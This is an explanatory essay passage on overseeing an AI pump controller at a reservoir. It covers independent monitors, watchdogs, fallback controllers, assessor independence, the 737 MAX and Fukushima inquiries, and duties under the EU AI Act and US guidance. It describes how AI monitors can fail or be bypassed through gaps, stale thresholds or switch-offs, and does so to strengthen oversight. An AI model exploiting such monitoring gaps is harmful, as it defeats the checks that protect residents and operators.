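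| The pumps deliver at most 20 m³ a minute | Inflow meter, every minute | More than 20 m³ a minute | Stop filling above 8 m at once and recalculate the threshold within a day | Engineer who set the threshold |
| The monitor is completing its checks | Heartbeat, every 10 seconds | No pulse for one minute | The watchdog stops the pumps at once | Control-system engineer |
| The AI is the version that engineers tested | Version number, with every command | Any other version | Switch to the fallback controller before the command reaches the pumps | Manager who approves updates |

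Buncefield shows why the last column matters. Supervisors repeatedly freed the stuck gauge, but no one was clearly responsible for finding out why it kept sticking. If that had been a named maintenance engineer's job, the company would at least have known whom to ask after the second or third time the gauge stuck.

The table also makes some omissions easier to spot. An engineer who can't fill in the signal for an assumption has found something the monitor doesn't check, such as a leaking second inlet. But the table would omit stale water until somebody thought to add a row for chlorine.

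Yang and colleagues note that monitors fail because of gaps in coverage, outdated information, wrong thresholds, service interruptions or too many alerts. They therefore want engineers to specify in advance what happens when a monitor fails. The company could add a sixth column for this. For example, if the inflow meter stopped working, the monitor could assume the larger pumps and use a threshold of 9.05 m until somebody repaired the meter.

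## Who is responsible for the checks, and how independent they are

Everyone the water company would make responsible for its monitored conditions, from the operator on shift to the manager who approves updates, works for the company. They know the reservoir best and may be careful and honest, but they answer to managers who want cheap electricity and few interruptions. The town therefore has reason to ask who else examines the monitor and what that person can do if it is faulty.

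### From specification to inspection

Oversight begins with whoever writes the specification. At the reservoir, this should be the water company, which knows the tank and what its customers expect. If the company lets the supplier of the AI controller set the limits, someone who has never seen the tank may decide how much gauge error to allow for.

*AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper from the British industry association techUK, says that most operators of critical infrastructure buy AI rather than build it, and recommends using the purchase as a point for checks. Before signing a contract, an operator can insist on test results, logs and the right to switch the AI off, but it has much less leverage afterwards. CISA suggests that contracts require suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and that they give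 the operator control over when AI features are on.

Ideally, a different contractor builds the monitor, and someone other than its programmers tests it by freezing the gauge and simulating floods. An assessor then judges whether these were the right tests and whether the results justify running the plant. Finally, an inspector, usually from a regulator, checks the assessor's work.

Adding reviewers helps little if each one reads only the previous one's report. Suppose testers find 80% of the mistakes in new monitors, the assessor finds half of those that remain, and the inspector finds half of the rest. Of every 100 mistakes, 5 survive. Now suppose the assessor reads only the testers' summary and the inspector reads only the assessor's. Neither can find a mistake that the testers missed, so 20 survive, even though the same three parties still approve the monitor.

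Mistakes also go uncorrected when each party assumes another has dealt with them, as with the missing padlock at Buncefield. CISA recommends defining the responsibilities of data owners, model developers and users in advance, partly to avoid confusion after an incident. At the reservoir, the most useful responsibility to record would be who tells the monitor's builder when the pumps change.

### Process plants, power grids and nuclear stations

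Three industries with long experience of protective equipment divide this work differently. The table uses US practice for nuclear power.

| | Process plants | North American grid | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who specifies the protection | The operating company, from a hazard analysis | The equipment owner, within NERC's standards | The plant owner, within the regulator's design criteria |
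| Who tests it | The company and its suppliers | The owner, at least every six calendar years for relays that don't monitor themselves | The owner and its suppliers |
| Who assesses it | SIL 1: an independent person. SIL 2: a person or department. SIL 3: a department or organisation. SIL 4: an organisation | The owner, who must investigate possible misoperations | People other than the original designers, then the regulator's staff |
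| Who inspects from outside | The national safety regulator | Regional bodies such as WECC, under NERC and a federal commission | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with inspectors based at each plant |
| Who hears of failures | The company, and the regulator if they are serious | NERC, every quarter | The regulator, if a safety function could have failed |

IEC 61508 sets the levels of independence for process plants. At SIL 2 and SIL 3 the standard allows a choice of level, and companies should choose the more independent assessor when a design is new, complex or unlike their earlier ones. A neural network that monitors a reservoir would probably meet all three conditions.

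Under IEC 61508, an "independent organisation" can be part of the same company. Even at SIL 4, a large company can use its own assessors if their management and resources are separate from those of the development team. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants such as refineries, calls for at least one senior, competent person on the assessment team who did not work on the design. For assessments during operation, that person must not operate or maintain the system. An engineer from the water company's next reservoir could therefore assess the float switch. She would bring useful knowledge and a fresh view, but she would work under the same chief executive as the people who operate it.

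Grid companies also assess their own equipment, but NERC limits what they can keep private. After a protective device disconnects equipment in circumstances that NERC's standard covers, the owner has 120 days to determine whether the device misoperated. Once the owner finds the cause of a misoperation, it has 60 days to write a plan to correct the problem or explain why it can't. Owners also send their data to NERC every quarter, so outsiders can calculate misoperation rates, such as the 4.3% in western North America. If water companies reported missed and needless interventions in the same way, a regulator could notice one brand of monitor failing at several sites before any single company did.

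Nuclear regulators examine important safety systems in great detail before a plant may rely on them. This takes time and specialised staff, and few water regulators could do the same for every pump station.

These rules were mostly written without learned monitors in mind. IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but that is only one possible use. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published joint principles that link the treatment of an AI system to its degree of autonomy and the consequences of its failure. On that basis, a program that sorts maintenance reports needs far less review than one that moves control rods. Likewise, the reservoir's AI controller would need much more review than a tool that predicts when a pump will need new bearings.

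### Pay, appointment, access and power

An assessor is institutionally independent to the extent that the company being assessed does not control the assessor's pay, appointment, access to evidence or power to stop operation. This kind of independence concerns people and organisations, unlike the statistical independence of two components' failures. Because it is a matter of degree, the town learns very little from the word "independent" on a certificate without the details.

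A consultant who hopes for another contract from the company being assessed has a reason to be lenient. The consultant's independence depends less on where the money comes from than on who can withhold it. US nuclear plants pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through compulsory fees, but a plant cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes a finding. A water regulator could similarly charge every water company a levy and pay the assessors itself.

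Letting companies choose their own assessors can distort the results even when nobody asks for a favour. If one of five assessment firms rarely finds faults, companies that want a quick certificate will gradually learn to hire it. Having a regulator assign the firm removes this pressure.

Assessors need access to more evidence than test reports, because otherwise they can judge only what the company chose to show. At the reservoir, the assessor would need the raw gauge readings, every command the monitor rejected, the dates when somebody switched the monitor off, and a chance to talk to operators without their manager present.

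The effect of a finding depends on the assessor's power to act on it. If an assessor can only recommend changes, the company may run the AI for another year with a monitoring threshold that the assessor found too high. But an inspector who can shut down the waterworks may hesitate to do so because the town needs water.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. Boeing selected and paid the engineers who acted on the FAA's behalf, and they worked within the company's management structure. The FAA oversaw the arrangement and could keep any task for its own staff.

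Boeing's 737 MAX had conventional software, not AI, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings from that sensor triggered the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

The US House transportation committee published its investigation in September 2020. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing did not share this with the FAA, although some of the Boeing employees who represented the agency knew about it. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

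Boeing therefore controlled the pay and largely controlled the appointments, but the most damaging failure was that the FAA's own engineers did not have access to the simulator result. They could refuse certification, but that power was of little use without the result, which would have let them question the single sensor and the assumption about pilots.

The FAA also made limited use of its power to ground aircraft. After the first accident, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the system. The agency issued instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded them three days after the second accident, when many other countries had already done so.

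This is strong evidence against delegation without full access, but weaker evidence against delegation itself. Manufacturers' employees had helped certify aircraft for decades while flying became much safer, and the FAA could not easily have hired enough specialists to replace them. Congress kept delegation in the law it passed in 2020, but required the FAA to approve the individuals manufacturers choose and strengthened protections against interference. A water regulator that relied on the company's own engineers could adopt both measures and also require the company to hand over the results of every failed test.

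### The Fukushima inquiry

State inspectors checked the Fukushima nuclear plant, which was run by the company TEPCO. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and disabled most of its power supply, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission with the power to demand documents. In July 2012 the commission concluded that the accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

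According to the commission, the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulators did not make the company act. Earlier, when a government safety commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, it asked the operating companies to write the justification for not doing so.

TEPCO neither paid nor appointed these regulators, so they were formally more independent than Boeing's representatives. But the main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the commission found that the regulator lacked expertise of its own. Officials who must ask a company what its data mean can see the data but can't interpret it independently. They are also likely to hesitate before ordering an expensive shutdown that they can't justify without the company's help.

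Japan replaced the regulator in September 2012 with a new authority outside that ministry. This change removed one conflict of interest, but expertise takes longer to build. An outside inspector who can't calculate the 9.3 m threshold for a town's reservoir may therefore add less safety than a company engineer who can.

### Which parts of the reservoir the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest technical duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. A town's reservoir is clearly part of the water supply, so whether this point covers an AI system used there depends on whether the system is intended as a safety component.

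Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. One example it gives is systems for monitoring water pressure. Monitors fit this description well, but a pump controller fits it poorly because the pumps need some controller to work at all.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, sharpens the distinction. Under its seventh recital, an AI system has a safety function if its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market or into service) intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not qualify.

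Under the Act, an AI controller for the reservoir that a supplier sells purely to cut electricity costs would probably not count as high-risk, even though it could flood a road. A neural network that stops the pumps when it predicts a flood would count as high-risk, unless an exemption applies. The simple monitor that compares the gauge reading with 9.3 m falls outside the Act, because a program that only executes rules written by people is not an AI system under its definition. An AI product that both saves electricity and prevents overflows would probably count as high-risk, since optimisation is not its only purpose.

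The company could therefore run its pumps with an AI controller and a simple monitor without either being high-risk. This is sensible in one respect, because it doesn't discourage companies from choosing a monitor that engineers can fully inspect. But the high-risk rules would then not require the company to have a monitor at all.

The Act's original definition of a safety component also covered components whose failure endangers people or property, which gave a stronger argument for including the controller. The legislators amended it because they thought it was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding, so a court could still decide a borderline case differently.

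Much now depends on how the supplier describes its product. Under the Act, sales material and instructions count as well as technical documents, so a supplier can't advertise overflow protection and then deny that the product has any safety purpose. But the supplier could stop advertising that protection, so a buyer who relies on the AI to prevent floods should get the supplier to state that purpose in writing.

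### Duties under the Act, and who checks them

For a high-risk monitor, the Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (here the water company). Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the water company must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, watch how it performs and suspend it if it presents a risk.

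The 2026 amendment weakened companies' general duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Companies now only have to take measures that support this knowledge. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. If the companies share their records, this data could show that one type of monitor misses the same hazard at several waterworks. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, but within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

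A near miss would usually not meet that definition. If the learned monitor misses a hazard but the float switch stops the pumps in time, the tank doesn't spill and nobody loses water, so there is no serious incident to report even though the monitor failed. NERC's rules on misoperations are better in this respect because they cover protection failures that cause no blackout.

Before any of this, the provider must show that its system meets the requirements. Under Article 43(2), providers of critical-infrastructure systems do this through internal control: they check their own quality management and technical documentation, then declare that the system conforms, without an outside assessor. If the water company trains a monitor for its own use, it becomes the provider as well as the deployer, so no other company has to be involved at any stage.

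Providers may also exempt a system on the high-risk list from the high-risk requirements if they conclude that it poses no significant risk. They must document this assessment and register the system, and the European Union's amendment simplifies the registration. Authorities can ask for the assessment, but they have to know what to ask about. The amendment also lets all small and medium-sized providers, which could easily include a specialist in reservoir monitors, use a simplified form of quality management that only the very smallest could use before.

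Under self-assessment, authorities can still investigate and demand corrections later, but an outsider may not examine the monitor until something has gone wrong. IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent as the consequences of failure grow, whereas Article 43(2) applies the same self-assessment procedure to every monitor for a water supply.

These duties do not apply yet. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and that the new date for those embedded in products is 2 August 2028. The legislators cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. This is a fair reason, because a company can do little to meet a standard that doesn't exist. Until the duties apply, a water company that wants these protections will have to write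 them into its contracts.

### Guidance in the United States and Britain

CISA and its partner agencies "encourage" operators to follow the guidance they published in December 2025, but it is voluntary. It states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", which rules out blaming the AI but doesn't specify which humans are responsible. After a flood at the reservoir, the supplier could blame the operator on shift, the operator could blame the engineer who set the threshold, and the engineer could blame the manager who bought larger pumps without telling anyone.

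CISA partly fills the gap by asking senior leaders to commit to oversight, operators to keep an inventory of AI components, and companies to conduct regular audits. For security audits, it also accepts proof that the AI supplier conducted them. That is practical for a small waterworks, but it means the supplier checks its own system, as a provider does under Article 43(2) of the EU AI Act.

An assessor would have trouble finding a suitable standard to apply. CISA notes that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing rather than industrial control, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. Audits are also harder, because people often can't trace why an AI made a particular decision. Another advantage of a simple monitor is that an auditor can check why it stopped the pumps, even if nobody can explain the AI's decision to run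 them.

The US Department of Homeland Security published a framework in November 2024 that assigns voluntary responsibilities to cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, public bodies and civil society. A 2026 SC Media column, *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, still recommends the framework as a source of shared expectations, though this gives it no official force.

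Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has chosen to work through the rules that companies already follow. This has the advantage that an experienced regulator with legal powers already enforces them. Its guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026, second edition), stresses clear accountability, proportionate assurance and effective oversight. Proportionate assurance is harder to apply, because somebody has to estimate how dangerous the AI is before deciding how carefully to examine it.

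techUK asks the British government to map where critical infrastructure uses AI and who is responsible for it. If regulators don't have such a map, they can't plan inspections properly. It also recommends adding AI to existing incident reports instead of creating new ones. For the water company, that might mean one extra line on a form, recording whether an AI chose the pump settings and whether the monitor intervened.

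### Frameworks for the electric sector

Several groups have tried to turn general advice into checks for power companies. In *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*, Rana presents AAIGF-E, a framework of 111 controls (safeguards or procedures that an auditor can look for) in 11 areas of risk. Rana links the controls to five existing sets of rules and guidance, including NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards, and describes the framework as an overlay on those standards rather than a replacement.

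According to Rana, no mandatory standard for the electric sector covers the integrity of AI models, drift detection, or how AI outputs influence operators. A company could therefore maintain every relay on schedule and still give its operators forecasts from a model that had become inaccurate. But existing duties still apply when an AI is involved, and a relay that disconnects a line needlessly is a misoperation whatever caused the command.

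One of Rana's papers is about "authority drift", in which AI in industrial systems gains operational authority. If approving the reservoir's filling plan becomes a formality, the AI has direct authority in practice, but the documents still describe it as an adviser. An assessor who reads only the documents will then choose checks that are too weak.

The main weakness of AAIGF-E is the lack of evidence that it works. Rana published it as a working paper in April 2026 and also offers advisory services and pilot assessments based on this research. A long list of controls can reveal omissions, but a company can satisfy most of the list and still have the wrong threshold. A useful trial would apply the framework to several utilities and count the serious faults it found that their ordinary audits had missed.

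*SAFERai*, a project led by the power industry research institute EPRI, evaluates an AI system by its purpose, the consequences of failure, its autonomy and its operating context. It also provides evidence templates and testing tools to use before deployment. This approach should suit control systems better than a single checklist for all AI systems, because the same forecasting model could be harmless when advising a planner but dangerous when operating a substation's switches.

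Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) helps electric utilities judge whether they are ready for AI. It attributes most failed AI projects to a mismatch between business needs and the organisation's abilities, rather than to the technology. According to a figure it cites, 95% of organisations get little or no measurable return on their AI investments. That figure concerns money rather than safety, but a company that doesn't know what its AI is for will also struggle to specify what the monitor should prevent.

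All three can improve a utility's expertise, but none makes the assessor independent, because a utility can fill in the templates and answer the questions itself.

Pendleton and colleagues also argue that governments and companies should adopt remedies now, before it becomes too costly to reverse course. They expect AI to displace workers and leave fewer chances for people to intervene. They compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began to add in the 1990s, which have exposed utilities to cyber threats ever since.

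The argument is most convincing for physical equipment and staff. A second gauge with its own cable is cheap to install while the tank is being refitted, and a company that has lost its last experienced pump operator can't quickly replace her. The argument is less convincing for detailed rules about AI models, which could be out of date within a year or two. A regulator could therefore require separate sensors and a working fallback now, and make the rules on model testing easier to revise.

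### Why auditing an AI developer is not enough

Much of the recent debate on outside checks is about the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators in these companies. Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas.

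Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argues that after outside testers find a problem, they cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools. The FAA also failed at this stage, after the first 737 MAX accident. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the main sources of risk, or protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, a company could cite a favourable audit after an accident even if the auditors had never examined the part that failed.

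At the reservoir, the auditors would almost certainly not have examined that part. An audit of a developer could establish that a model follows instructions reliably or refuses dangerous requests, but not that the gauge reads at most 0.2 m too low, that the pumps stop within 4 minutes, or that the float switch works. These facts are specific to one site and can change whenever a technician replaces a part. The reservoir's controller might not contain a general-purpose model, in which case an audit of OpenAI or Anthropic would be irrelevant to it.

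Developer audits can still help the water company choose a supplier, and they may reveal a fault that affects thousands of customers. But they do not replace inspecting the monitor where it is installed.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment

The case for letting the water company assess its own monitor is stronger than the 737 MAX might suggest. The company's engineers know that the gauge sticks in frost and that demand jumps after a football match. An outsider could take weeks to learn this, or might never learn it.

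If a company retrains its AI every month and an outside assessment takes three months, each assessment will be out of date before it is finished. The company would have to either stop updating the AI or run versions that no outsider has examined. A rule that forced it to keep using an old version when demand changed could reduce safety.

An outside assessment may also cost more than it saves. Suppose one costs €40,000 every five years, or €8,000 a year, and a flood would cause €2 million of damage. If the tank would otherwise flood once in 20 years, the expected damage is €100,000 a year, so the assessment pays for itself if it prevents at least 8% of floods. If the tank would otherwise flood only once in 340 years, the expected damage is about €5,900 a year, which is less than the assessment costs.

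But the company has to know which of these cases it is in, and an estimate of 340 years may be based on a mistaken assumption. A company that is wrongly confident will conclude it doesn't need an assessor. This is the strongest reason to require at least one outside assessment of every new installation, regardless of the company's own figures.

The plant's design allows most of the benefits of both outside and in-house assessment. The threshold, gauge, stopping time and float switch rarely change, and the protection depends mainly on them. An outside assessor could examine them before the AI goes into service and again whenever one changes. The company itself could assess each monthly version of the AI, because the monitor's guarantee does not depend on how the AI works.

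The assessor would still need information between visits, because retraining can make the AI cause more hazards. The company could send the regulator a monthly count of the monitor's interventions, misses and periods out of service. If interventions doubled after an update, the assessor could return early and ask for the raw records. The regulator would choose the assessor and pay the fee from a levy, so the assessor would not lose next year's work by writing a critical report.

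The assessor's power to stop operation is easier to arrange at the reservoir than in aviation. Grounding an aircraft fleet strands passengers and is expensive, so regulators are slow to do it. An assessor who doubted the reservoir's AI could order the company to switch to the fallback controller the same day, and the town would still have water. If the fault were in the gauge or the float switch, the order would have to cover the fallback as well, and company staff would have to measure the level and control the pumps by hand at the tank.
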